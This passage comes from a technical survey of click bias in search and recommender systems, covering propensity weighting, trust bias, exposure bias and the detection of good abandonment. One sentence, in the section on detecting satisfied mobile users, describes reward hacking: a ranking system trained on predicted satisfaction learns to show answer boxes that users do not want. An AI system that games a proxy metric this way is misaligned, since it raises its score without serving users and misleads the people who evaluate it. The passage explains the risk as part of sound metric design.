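Developers need only the ratios between positions, since multiplying every examination probability *e* by the same number doesn't change which order scores best. To measure these ratios, Joachims and colleagues have the search engine randomly swap the first result with one further down on some pages before displaying them. When a result moves down, the fall in its click rate gives the ratio between the two positions. The swaps must be random so that the results compared at the two positions are equally relevant on average. The researchers ran these swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, down to the 21st position. The smallest examination probability they estimated was about 0.12 times that of the first position.

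The swaps make the search engine worse for the people using it. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in Google's email and file search. A click on the first result scored 1, a click on the second 1/2, a click on the third 1/3, and so on. Shuffling the top three email results lowered the average score by 14%, and shuffling the top five file results lowered it by 31%. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 7% in email and 12% in files.

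Swaps between neighbouring results further down had no statistically significant effect. A developer can multiply the ratios from such swaps together. For example, if users examine the second position half as often as the first, and the third 80% as often as the second, they examine the third 40% as often as the first. But lower positions get fewer clicks, so the experiment may have to run longer.

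Wang and colleagues then tried to avoid swaps by using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing what the log doesn't show and updating the estimates to fit those guesses.

1. Start with a guess for the examination probability *e* of each position and the relevance *r* of each result.
2. For each non-click, work out the chance that the user examined the result and the chance that it was relevant. If *e* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3, these are 0.2 × 0.7/0.94, or 15%, and 0.8 × 0.3/0.94, or 26%.
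3. Count that non-click as 15% of an examination and 26% of a relevant result. Count each click as a whole one of both. Average these to get new values of *e* and *r*.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

With 60 clicks in 1,000 displays, the algorithm stops at an *e* of 0.2 and an *r* of 0.3 because another step wouldn't change them. But it would also stop at 0.3 and 0.2, or at 0.1 and 0.6, because each pair predicts 60 clicks. To choose between them, the developer needs results that appeared in more than one position.

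This is hard in email search, where only one person may ever click a given message. Wang and colleagues predict relevance from measurable features of the query and the message, so that similar messages in different positions can be treated as the same message. Their estimates of examination came close to those from random swaps. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that if the features predict relevance badly, the examination estimates will be wrong too. At eBay, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) found in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* that propensities from a different method gave a better search engine than those from expectation-maximisation.

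Agarwal and colleagues approximated random swaps using existing logs. Companies often test two ranking programs by assigning searches to them at random, and the programs sometimes put the same result in different places. Suppose one program handles 9,000 searches and ranks a certain kind of result first, while the other handles 1,000 and ranks it fourth. These results get 2,160 clicks from the first program and 60 from the second. Dividing by the number of searches gives click rates of 24% and 6%, so users examine the fourth position a quarter as often as the first.

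This works even if no query occurs twice, because the developer can compute where the other program would have put the result. But the two programs must receive the same mix of queries. A random test guarantees that, but comparing last winter's program with this summer's does not, since people may be searching for different things. Because the method requires no extra data collection, a developer can also estimate examination separately for different kinds of search, such as looking for a particular page and looking for information.

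### Why trust bias defeats the weights

The eye-tracking studies suggested that people click top results partly because they trust the search engine. If so, mistaken clicks are more common at the top of the page, which breaks the assumption that they are equally common everywhere. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that no choice of weights can then reliably produce the correct ranking, except in a special case they consider too unlikely to matter.

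The problem appears in the example of the two equally good results if users still click every relevant result they examine but now also click some irrelevant ones.

| | High position | Low position |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user examines the result | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that she clicks it if she examines it and it is irrelevant | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Clicks in 1,000 displays, if the result is relevant to 30% of users | 380 | 67 |
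| Relevance estimated by plain weighting | 0.475 | 0.335 |
| Relevance estimated by the affine correction | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Plain weighting now favours the high result, although the two are equally good. The developer can't choose weights that correct this without already knowing how relevant the results are. If both are irrelevant to everybody, the high result gets 200 clicks and the low one gets 10, so a low click would have to count 20 times as much as a high one to make them equal. If both are relevant to everybody, they get 800 and 200 clicks, so a low click should count only 4 times as much.

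Multiplying clicks can't solve this because trust adds clicks. Vardasbi and colleagues write the chance of a click as:

P(click) = α*r* + β

Here β is the chance that a user examines an irrelevant result and clicks it anyway, and α is the amount by which relevance raises the chance of a click. Their affine correction subtracts β before it divides:

estimated relevance = (click rate − β) / α

In the high position, β is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and α is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A click therefore counts as (1 − 0.2)/0.6, or 1.33, and a non-click counts as −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. The 380 clicks add up to about 507 and the 620 non-clicks to about −207, for a total of 300. In the low position, a click counts as 5.21 and a non-click as −0.05.

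A non-click now counts against a result, and counts for more at the top. The penalty is just large enough to cancel the clicks that an irrelevant result would get in that position, so the developer is still not assuming that the user rejected anything. If there are no mistaken clicks, β is zero and the penalty disappears, leaving plain weighting.

*Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* had earlier estimated trust by expectation-maximisation and given less weight to clicks that were less likely to be genuine. This method did better than plain weighting, but Vardasbi and colleagues prove that it is also biased. In their simulations, the affine correction performed almost as well as training on the true relevance when position bias was mild. The affine correction needed more than a million clicks to beat the other methods in every setting, and with few clicks it was sometimes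 slightly worse.

It also requires accurate values of α and β. If the developer enters 0.15 for β in the high position, the estimate averages 0.38 instead of 0.30, no matter how many clicks there are. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, propose a method that doesn't need these values in advance. It uses click rates to separate results that users are equally likely to examine into a relevant group and an irrelevant one. This works only if the search engine has shown each result often enough for its click rate to indicate which group it belongs to.

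### The chance of showing and the chance of examining

A user may fail to examine an item because the system never showed it, or because she didn't look at it when it did. The overall probability is a product:

P(examined) = P(shown) × P(examined | shown)

The system chooses which items to show, so when it picks some at random, it can log the probability it used. The log doesn't record whether the user looked, so the developer has to estimate the probability of that by swapping items' positions or using a model. If a system shows an item in a random 5% of searches, and users examine that place on the page 20% of the time, the probability that a user sees the item is 1%, so each click on it should count as 100.

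If the system never shows an item, the probability is zero and the derivation fails at its last step. The item may be relevant to 30% of users, but it gets no clicks, and multiplying zero clicks by any weight gives zero, not 300. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) notes that this happens whenever a system cuts its list off after a fixed number of results. The paper adapts a method that economists use to study wages, which are observed only for people who have jobs. The method predicts which items the system will show, then uses that prediction to adjust the estimate of what users would click. It extrapolates from the items users saw, so it can go wrong if the hidden items differ in ways the data don't capture. Showing a few hidden items at random would provide direct evidence.

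When an assistant gives only one answer, the developer knows the answer was displayed and has to infer only whether the user read it and whether she would react if she liked it. The log contains no reactions to the answers the assistant could have given but didn't.

### Recommenders, where most items stay hidden

A music service may offer millions of songs, but any one listener has come across very few of them, so the absence of a reaction to a song doesn't mean the listener dislikes it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this problem exposure bias in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. They warn that it can grow over time, because the system selects what to show next based on reactions to what it has already shown.

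According to *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023), systems that pick candidates from a whole catalogue commonly treat every item without a reaction as a possible negative. Systems that rank a shortlist can use only the items that they displayed and the user ignored. These items are better evidence of dislike, but the user will not have looked at some of them.

*Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) estimates exposure and preference together. Exposure here means that the user has come across the item, so it covers both showing and noticing. Suppose a listener loves Radiohead and has a 50% chance of knowing any given song. If she knew a certain Radiohead song, there is a 90% chance that she would have played it. She hasn't played it, so the probability that she knows it falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If she knew a certain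 polka, there is only a 10% chance that she would have played it, so when she hasn't, the probability that she knows it is 0.45/0.95, or 47%. The unplayed polka therefore counts as evidence of dislike about five times as heavily as the Radiohead song. The published model uses bell curves instead of yes-or-no probabilities, but it follows the same logic.

The model can also use other evidence of exposure. A New Yorker has probably heard of more restaurants in New York than in Las Vegas, so not visiting a New York restaurant is stronger evidence of her taste. Without such evidence, the reasoning is somewhat circular. If the listener has heard the Radiohead song and hates it, the model will probably infer that she hasn't heard it, and may keep recommending it.

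Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, object that this approach learns mostly from popular items, because those are the ones users have probably seen, and so predicts badly for rare ones. They propose to count every pair of a user and an item partly as a like and partly as a dislike. If *Y* is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and *e* is the probability of exposure, the pair counts as a like with weight *Y*/*e* and as a dislike with weight 1 − *Y*/*e*. When *e* is 0.2, the weights are:

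| | Weight as a like | Weight as a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 5 | −4 |
| No click | 0 | 1 |

Inverse propensity weighting counts every non-click as a full dislike, then corrects the overcount by giving clicks a negative weight in the dislike total. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the user would like the item in 30% of them. If there are 60 clicks, and each counts as five likes and subtracts four dislikes, the clicks add up to 300 likes and reduce the 940 dislikes from non-clicks by 240, to 700. Both totals are correct, even though the developer doesn't know which of the 940 users disliked the item.

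The search method only had to put results in order, so it needed no dislikes. This model has to predict how likely each user is to like each item, and if it learned only from likes, it could predict 100% for everything. Wang and colleagues noticed the same difference in email search, where plain weighting worked for training that compares results but not for training that scores each result separately.

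Negative weights can distort the predictions of a model flexible enough to memorise the data. In their test with real ratings, Saito and colleagues train their model on squared error. For a single click with an *e* of 0.2, the error for a prediction *x* is 5(1 − *x*)² − 4*x*². This is lowest when *x* is 5, although a probability can't exceed 1. For a single non-click, it is lowest at 0. If the model has to make the same prediction for all 1,000 pairs, the total error is lowest at 0.30, which is the correct value. So the method depends on the model grouping similar users and items. Saito and colleagues also clip small values of *e*, which shrinks the negative weights.

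The exposure probabilities are the weakest part of the method. Saito and colleagues estimate them from popularity, by dividing an item's clicks by those of the most popular item and taking the square root. A song with 100 clicks, on a service where the top song has 10,000, gets an exposure probability of 0.1, so each of its clicks counts as 10. That may be right if few people came across the song, but if the service showed it to everyone and nearly everyone disliked it, the formula makes it look ten times as popular as it was. They recognise that one value per item may be too simple, because an active user comes across far more items than an occasional one.

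## Do these corrections work on real logs?

Propensity weighting gives the right ranking if users behave as the click model assumes and the developer knows how often they examine each position. A developer can't be sure of either with real users. In studies, weighting improved several working search engines but made almost no difference on the largest public click log that also has expert ratings.

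### Tests on working search engines

"Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback", which introduced weighted training, tested it on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. After measuring examination with random swaps, the paper trained one engine on 21 days of weighted clicks, only about 7,200 in total, and another on the same clicks without weights. To compare the engines, it merged their results into one list and recorded which engine's results each user clicked more. Both engines' results appear at similar heights in such a list, so position bias favours neither.

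The weighted engine beat the unweighted one in 95 searches and lost in 60, with 102 ties. It beat arXiv's existing engine in 87 searches and lost in 48, with 83 ties. Chance would rarely produce either margin (p = 0.006 and p = 0.001). The first comparison is more informative because both engines learned from the same clicks. The existing engine used hand-picked settings that may have been easy to beat. The test was small and covered only one specialised site.

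When people search their own files and messages, they often click nothing if the relevant result is far down the page, and searches without clicks drop out of the training data. Google's *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (Wang, Bendersky and colleagues, 2016) corrected for this and found significant improvements in live experiments on one of the world's largest personal search engines.

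In 2018, Wang and colleagues studied random swaps in Google's email and file search. They trained on one week of about four million queries from each service and tested on the next week. Weighting raised the ranking score by 2.14% in email but only 0.15% in file search. With propensities estimated without swaps, the score rose 1.95% in email and fell 0.07% in file search. They weighted the test clicks by the propensities from the swaps, so an error in those propensities would distort the test as well as the training. They note that this measure had agreed with earlier live experiments. At eBay, Aslanyan and Porwal also found that their weighted engine outperformed one with no correction.

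### Baidu's search log

In 2022, researchers released 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, along with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. They found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected a problem with those experiments because a random order scored higher than any trained model. The original team had also taken its examination probabilities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data.

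Hager and colleagues repeated the work more carefully. They removed placeholder results, which made up about a fifth of the log, and used four methods to estimate how often users examine each position. The estimates were broadly similar and showed that users examine the top positions far more than the lower ones, so there was a bias to correct. They then trained ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions and scored the rankings against the experts' ratings. The score is the sum of the ratings of the top ten results, with higher places counting more. A random order scores 6.69.

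| How the model learns from clicks | No correction | Propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| Compares all the results in a list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Compares pairs, with more weight on mistakes near the top | 8.23 | not tested | 8.22 |

In small models that took their inputs from an already trained language model, the corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, while the choice of training method changed it by 0.7. When Hager and colleagues trained a language model itself on the clicks, weighting lowered the score from 8.48 to 7.45 when training compared whole lists. When training scored each result separately, weighting lowered it from 7.25 to 6.30, which is worse than a random order.

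The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks. The most successful one cut the prediction error by 4% to 8%, depending on the inputs. But a model that accounts for users clicking more at the top will predict clicks better even if it has learned nothing new about the pages.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, beat every model trained on clicks. It ranks pages by how often they contain the words of the query, with more weight on rare words. BM25 scored 9.54. Some of the click-trained models received the BM25 score as an input, but even the best of these scored only 7.81.

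One likely reason is that the test data differed from the training data. The models learned from the ten or so results that Baidu showed, but the experts also rated pages sampled from the top 1,000 candidates. Baidu's engine would have kept most pages that barely match the query off the first page, so a model trained on clicks has little chance to learn how bad they are. BM25 ranks those pages near the bottom by design. Also, only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. These differences could explain why BM25 did so well, but it is less clear why they would cancel the benefit of weighting, since the unweighted models faced the same test.

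Users and experts may also want different things, as Chapelle and Zhang found. Users' clicks decided which engine won on arXiv, but experts decided at Baidu. Weighting may have produced rankings that Baidu's users would like better but its experts would not, and only a live test could show whether it did.

### How noisy clicks defeat a correct method

Weighting can also fail when its assumptions hold. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) simulated a million searches using pages that experts had rated for Yahoo. The weighted method was given the true examination probabilities, so it had no estimation errors. Weighted training worked well when simulated users clicked every relevant result they examined and 10% of the irrelevant ones. In a much noisier setting, users clicked 60% of the most relevant results they examined and 40% of the irrelevant ones. There,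 the weighted engine was still worse after a million searches than the one it was meant to replace.

The mistaken clicks were equally common in every position, so the proof that such clicks don't change the best order still applied. But the proof concerns averages, and a million searches weren't enough to get close to them. In tenth place, the most relevant page got about 6 clicks per 100 displays and an irrelevant one about 4, compared with 10 and 1 in the milder setting. Users examined tenth place only 10% of the time, so each click there counts as 10, and a few accidental ones can easily reverse the order.

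When the simulated users never looked past tenth place, one version of the weighted method did slightly better than the old engine under heavy noise. This cutoff breaks the method's assumptions, but it probably helped by removing the rare clicks with the largest weights. Clipping also reduces the influence of large weights, but the training objective Jagerman and colleagues describe doesn't include it, so a clipped version might have done better.

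Real searchers are probably less erratic than the users in the noisy simulation, since their clicks in the eye-tracking studies mostly agreed with judges' preferences. The noisy simulation may still be the better guide for signals that are weaker evidence of quality than search clicks.

### When position and relevance can't be separated

More data doesn't help if the old engine always puts the same results in the same places. Suppose it always shows page A first and page B second, and users click A in 40% of searches and B in 20%. Assume that everyone examines the first result. At least three explanations fit the log perfectly:

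| Chance that users examine second place | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% | A first |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | Either |
| 25% | 40% | 80% | B first |

More searches with the same ranking would give the same two click rates. But if the engine sometimes showed B first, the developer could tell which explanation was right by whether users clicked it 20%, 40% or 80% of the time. The same ambiguity arises when a reward model learns from copied answers.

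Moving some pages between positions may not be enough to work out their relevance from clicks. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with four pages. The search engine sometimes swaps A with B in the top two places, and sometimes C with D in the bottom two, but never moves a page from one pair to the other. The click rates show that A's relevance is 90%, B's is 80%, and C is twice as relevant as D. But C's relevance could be 50% if users examine third place 80% of the time, or 100% if they examine it 40% of the time, so the developer can't tell whether C belongs above A or below B. To find out, the engine would have to show C or D in one of the top two places.

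Companies often avoid needing exact swaps by predicting relevance from a page's features, as Google did with email, so that similar pages can substitute for each other. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) tested this by simulating clicks on pages from Bing. When the model could represent users' behaviour exactly, it recovered the true position effect even though the old engine never changed its order.

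It failed when the old engine ranked pages using information that the new model didn't have. Suppose the old engine promotes pages from trusted publishers, the new model has no record of the publisher, and the promoted pages are twice as relevant as other pages with the same recorded features. If users examine first place twice as often as second, the promoted pages in first place will get four times as many clicks as the others in second. The new model attributes the whole difference to position, so it counts a click in second place as four when it should count as two.

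To test this, Hager and colleagues let the old engine use 136 features of each page and gave the new model only 100. The new model's estimate of position bias was wrong, and the error grew as the old engine's rankings became less random. They then weighted each display by the inverse of the probability that the old engine would show that page in that position. This reduced the error when the old engine varied its order, but not when the order was fixed. Some error remained even with completely random rankings, because the new model lacked the other 36 features.

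The same problem may affect the Baidu results. The four estimates of examination agreed, which suggests that the log contained enough movement between positions. But the researchers believe Baidu probably moved results using information about the search that isn't in the log. If those moves put results higher when users were more likely to want them, all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

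### Click behaviour that weights can't correct

Even with plenty of movement, this kind of correction can't handle some click behaviour. Oosterhuis considers any method that turns each click or non-click into a number, based only on how the item was displayed, and then averages the numbers. These methods include both plain weighting and the affine correction for trust bias.

1. For a given display, let a click count as *u* and a non-click as *v*. With plain weighting, *u* is 1/*e* and *v* is 0.
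2. If users click with probability *c*, the average is *cu* + (1 − *c*)*v*, which equals *v* + *c*(*u* − *v*).
3. For the estimate to be unbiased, this must equal the relevance *r*. Solving for *c* gives *c* = (*r* − *v*)/(*u* − *v*).
4. Since *u* and *v* are fixed for that display, a graph of *c* against *r* must be a straight line.

If the engine doesn't control how it displays items, this condition has to hold for every display. The cascade model satisfies it. If there is a 70% chance that a user reaches a result without having clicked anything above it, she clicks it with probability 0.7*r*, which is linear in *r*.

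But suppose users look over the whole list and choose one item, with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the list's total relevance. If the other items' relevances add up to 0.5, users choose an item with a relevance of 0.5 half the time, and an item with a relevance of 1 two thirds of the time. An estimate that is correct for relevances of 0 and 0.5 will therefore give 0.67 instead of 1 for the most relevant item, however much data the developer collects.

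This can be a problem even for a search engine, which only needs the right order. Better items get more clicks when the competition is the same, but an item with a relevance of 0.8 gets chosen only 40% of the time if the relevances of the other items add up to 1.2. It then looks worse than the item with a relevance of 0.5 that users chose half the time from a weaker list.

A click model can represent this kind of choice because it doesn't have to average separate clicks. But Oosterhuis shows that, with unlimited data, the model is certain to find the true relevances only if no other values fit the log equally well. Nobody has a general way to check this for a large neural network.

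### What randomisation buys and what it costs

Random swaps directly address the problem of fixed positions. They also protect against hidden information, because they don't depend on the information the old engine had about the page.

Swapping results harms users little if few searches are affected. Swapping the first two lowered Google's ranking score by 7% in email and 12% in file search, so doing it in 1% of searches would lower the average score by about 0.07% and 0.12%. Weighting gained 2.14% in email, so the swaps would easily be worthwhile. In file search it gained 0.15%, which barely makes up for the loss while the swaps continue, but the developer can stop them once the examination ratios are known.

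A search engine can also learn continuously from randomised results, without estimating examination. Jagerman and colleagues tested an online method that draws each list at random but favours the results it currently ranks best. When a user clicks a result, the method infers that she prefers it to the unclicked ones above it, much like the skip-above rule. It then corrects for how likely each order was. If the engine is three times as likely to show A above B as B above A, a preference inferred from the common order counts as 1/4 and one from the rare order counts as 3/4. Over many searches the two orders have equal influence, which removes the tendency of skip-above preferences to reverse the existing ranking.

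In the simulations, this online method performed much better than weighting under heavy noise and strong position bias. Weighting did better when clicks were fairly reliable, position bias was mild and users could reach every result. Early users of the online method got clearly worse results than the old engine gave, but the method overtook that engine within 2,000 searches in the milder setting and 21,000 in the noisy one.

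A developer can also use the weighted method without random lists and put each newly trained engine into service, where it collects the data for training the next one. When Jagerman and colleagues did this every 200,000 searches, users got better results sooner if clicks were reliable. With very noisy clicks, the rankings ended up worse than if the old engine had never been replaced.

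## When a user leaves without clicking, was the need met?

Click models and propensity weights account for results that users never looked at, but they still treat a click as the sign of a useful result. That assumption fails when the results page itself answers the question. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate at the top of the page and leave, and the log looks the same as if they had found nothing and given up.

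*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page meets the user's need, so she has no reason to click or search again. To estimate how common this was, the researchers took 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, half from phones and half from PCs. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked anything nor searched again within 24 hours.

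The log didn't record what these users wanted, so the researchers judged each query themselves. They first asked whether an ideal results page could answer it. They decided it could for a taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, but not for free ringtones, since the user presumably wanted the actual ringtones.

| Country | Phone queries an ideal page might have answered | PC queries an ideal page might have answered |
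|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then checked Google's real results for these queries. On average, the page clearly or possibly answered 70% of the phone queries and 56% of the PC queries. It didn't answer the taxi search, because it gave no fare.

Phones probably came out higher because web pages loaded slowly on them in 2008 and people used them for quick facts. About 28% of the answerable American queries on PCs were for a local address or phone number, compared with 43% on phones.

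These figures depend on guesses about what people wanted, and the researchers give an example of how such guesses go wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for the name of one of the teams, IUPUI. He read the university's full name on the results page and put his phone away. They would have classed his query as a search for a homepage, which a results page can't satisfy.

### Signals that separate satisfied users from those who gave up

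In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) gave 60 people five tasks that a results page could answer, such as converting a measurement or finding a celebrity's hair colour. After each task, users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as satisfied. Users most often found what they needed in an answer box on the results page (56%). Another 11% found it in the text under a result and 7% in an image, while 25% had to open a website.

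The researchers also recorded what was on the phone's screen. They estimated how long a user spent reading an answer by multiplying the time it was visible by the share of the screen it filled. If an answer fills half the screen for ten seconds and then a fifth of it for five seconds, the estimate is 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.

Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, probably because a user who stays for 40 seconds may be reading an answer or still looking for one. Measures of what had been on the screen were more useful, though their correlations with satisfaction were all weak (the strongest was −0.29). Satisfied users tended to spend more time on answer boxes, relative to the boxes' size, while dissatisfied users tended to swipe further and see more of the ordinary results.

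Rewording the query was a stronger sign of dissatisfaction (−0.35), though the study's method partly guaranteed this. When a user was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled her last query a success and all her earlier ones failures.

Not rewording an abandoned query was poor evidence that the user was satisfied. Williams and colleagues tested a rule that treats an abandoned query as a success unless the user rewords it. The rule was right 61% of the time, while calling every abandoned query a failure was right 68% of the time. A model that combined screen behaviour with information about the query and session was right 75% of the time.

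They repeated the test on about 3,500 abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs and had crowd workers judge whether each user was satisfied. The combined model was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every query a failure. The crowd workers weren't very reliable either, since the first two to judge a query agreed only 73% of the time.

The researchers could raise accuracy to 78% in the user study and 70% on the logs by including data on what was on the page, such as a weather box. They left this data out of their main model because a search engine controls what it displays. If the model counts weather boxes as a sign of satisfaction, a ranking program trained to increase predicted satisfaction may learn to show them to people who don't want them. This would be reward hacking, because predicted satisfaction would rise without users being any happier.

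On PCs, mouse movements can be used in place of swipes. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020) used 107 abandoned searches from a study in which people looked up facts such as Brad Pitt's age. By the users' own ratings, 77 were good abandonments and 30 were bad. Users spent about the same time on the page in both cases. Given one good and one bad abandonment, the best model would tell which was which about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The labels were crude, because the study counted an abandonment as good only if the user had noticed an information panel and found it useful, so it counted an abandonment as bad even when the user found the answer elsewhere on the page.

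Even if a developer knew exactly what users looked at, a missing click could still mislead. In *Why Don't You Click* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), 18 students saw one search result at a time for 2.5 seconds before they could click it, skip it or end the search. They left 85.9% of the results unclicked, and later rated 46.8% of those as not useful at all and about a quarter as very useful. The standard click models would count all these non-clicks against the results. The researchers deliberately chose searches that seldom need a click, so these percentages don't describe ordinary searching.

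### Abandonment in voice assistants

People who speak to an assistant click even less. *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) reports 0.67 clicks per results page for ordinary mobile searches and 0.30 for spoken conversations with a phone assistant. The assistant often answers directly, and the user can say "show me the third one" instead of tapping it.

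A spoken request is also harder to judge by itself. In one example from Kiseleva and colleagues, a user planning a weekend asks about the weather, then about hotels, then for the cheapest ones, then for directions to one of them. The assistant mishears the next request and loses track of the conversation, so she has to start the hotel search again. She clicks on little along the way, and a developer can't tell how the task ended from an early request that worked. The team therefore predicted satisfaction with whole tasks. Their predictions were right 71% of the time using clicks and queries, and 81% when they added touch and reading behaviour.

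A smart speaker without a screen has no touch or reading behaviour to record. *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants* (Hashemi, Williams and colleagues, 2018) relied instead on the sequence of spoken requests. In one example, a user asks the speaker to set an appointment, and it reads the details back. She is probably satisfied if she answers "Yes, thanks", but probably not if she answers "Cancel". In another, a user asks for songs by a singer called Alex, and the speaker starts phoning a contact called Alex. She tells it to stop and repeats the request, but it searches the web instead, and she says "Cancel".

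Their model learns which kinds of requests tend to follow each other in satisfying and unsatisfying tasks. This works when the user says something more. If she says "play some jazz music" and then nothing else, the model can predict how such requests usually turn out, but it has no evidence about whether she liked what came on.

A user's situation can also affect whether an answer satisfies her. Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017), in *Evaluating Personal Assistants on Mobile devices*, point out that a user may be satisfied with an experience in a hotel lobby with fast wifi but frustrated by the same experience while driving with a slow connection. The driver may stop responding because she has to watch the road.

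### Microsoft's session success rate

To test changes on random groups of users, search companies need a measure of success that they can compute on live traffic. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues noted in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016) that earlier studies had detected good abandonment only offline, in hand-labelled data. The most developed live measure is the session success rate, which Hwang and colleagues describe in a November 2026 paper from Microsoft.

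They began by having trained judges watch video recordings of whole search sessions and review the queries, clicks and time spent on each page. Each label was based on at least two judgements. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity. An abandoned query was any query without a click, even if the user then searched again. The Google researchers had left out queries that users followed with another search, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

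| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 4,684 | 325 | 93.5% |
| Abandoned queries | 1,008 | 887 | 53.2% |
| All queries | 5,692 | 1,212 | 82.4% |

So 53.2% of the abandonments were good, and 6.5% of the queries with clicks failed. These aren't the rates for Microsoft's traffic as a whole, because the researchers oversampled mobile sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret. It's hard to say whether this raised or lowered the share of good abandonments. Sessions with several queries probably contain more failures, but the 2009 study found more good abandonment on phones.

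The judges inferred from users' behaviour whether they had succeeded, without asking them. The model later uses some of that behaviour to predict the judges' verdicts. For example, if the judges wrongly treat heavy scrolling as a sign of struggling and the model learns to do the same, the model will look accurate on the cases that both get wrong.

The model doesn't see the videos. It works from the clicks, the order and timing of queries, the time on the results page, what was visible, scrolling, and whether the user reworded her query in a way that suggests she was struggling. It treats queries with and without clicks separately:

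- After a click, a long stay on the page she opened, little scanning of the results and no struggling count towards success. A short stay followed by more struggling counts towards failure.
- Without a click, the model looks for a user who spent meaningful time on the results page, didn't scroll down at once, didn't search deep into the list and didn't struggle with a reworded query.

No single signal is enough to tell whether the need was met. A long stay may mean the user read the answer if they scrolled little, but if they scrolled a lot and reworded the query, it suggests they couldn't find it.

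Hwang and colleagues measure the model's performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognises. Giving every query the same verdict scores 0.5, as does random guessing on average. On abandoned queries, the model scores 0.68 and Microsoft's earlier rule scores 0.45, which is worse than chance.

With a score of 0.68, the model misclassifies about 600 of the 1,895 abandonments if it is equally good at recognising successes and failures. An abandonment in this sample has a 53% chance of being good before the model classifies it. That chance rises to about 71% if the model labels it a success and falls to about 35% if the model labels it a failure. These labels are useful for comparing thousands of sessions but are weak evidence about any one of them. Williams and colleagues' figures for their log data also give a balanced accuracy of 0.68.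 The two samples are too different to compare closely, but good abandonment still isn't easy to detect after a decade of work.

Over all queries, the model scores 0.75. A rule that counts every click as a success and every abandonment as a failure would score about 0.78, based on Hwang and colleagues' counts, because queries with clicks succeeded much more often than abandoned ones. Hwang and colleagues don't make this comparison because the rule treats all abandonments the same.

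The click rule would give misleading results in the experiments for which Microsoft built the measure. Suppose a new results page answers more questions directly, so that in 5% of searches users get the answer without the click they used to need. Nobody is worse off, but the success rate falls by five points under the click rule. The model should show a smaller fall, since it classifies perhaps two thirds of good abandonments as successes.

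The researchers score a session by averaging the verdicts on its queries. If only the last of three queries succeeds, the session scores one third. They also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average matched the judges better. The session scores have a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

### Agreement with how often people return

Hwang and colleagues then compared the session success rate with sessions per user across 12 randomised experiments. Sessions per user, a common measure in search experiments, counts how often people use the search engine, on the theory that they come back more if it works for them.

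| Change tested | Both measures moved the same way | Success rate didn't move significantly | Measures moved in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The success rate changed significantly in eight experiments and agreed with sessions per user in seven of them. If agreement were a coin flip, seven or more matches would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The agreement comes almost entirely from changes to ranking and presentation. For other changes, such as those to the wider interface or to how the search engine makes money, there is little sign that the two measures agree.

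The researchers chose all 12 experiments because each had significantly changed sessions per user, so the comparison can't show how the success rate behaves when return visits stay the same. Sessions per user is also an imperfect standard, because someone who fails to find an answer may return an hour later to try again. Hwang and colleagues accept that the agreement doesn't prove that either measure captures satisfaction.

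In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment, where users leave without clicking because their need was met, fell. The company might have launched the change based on clicks alone, but the overall success rate hadn't improved significantly. In another experiment, a click measure got worse while predicted good abandonment rose. Both times, the team investigated further before deciding whether to launch.

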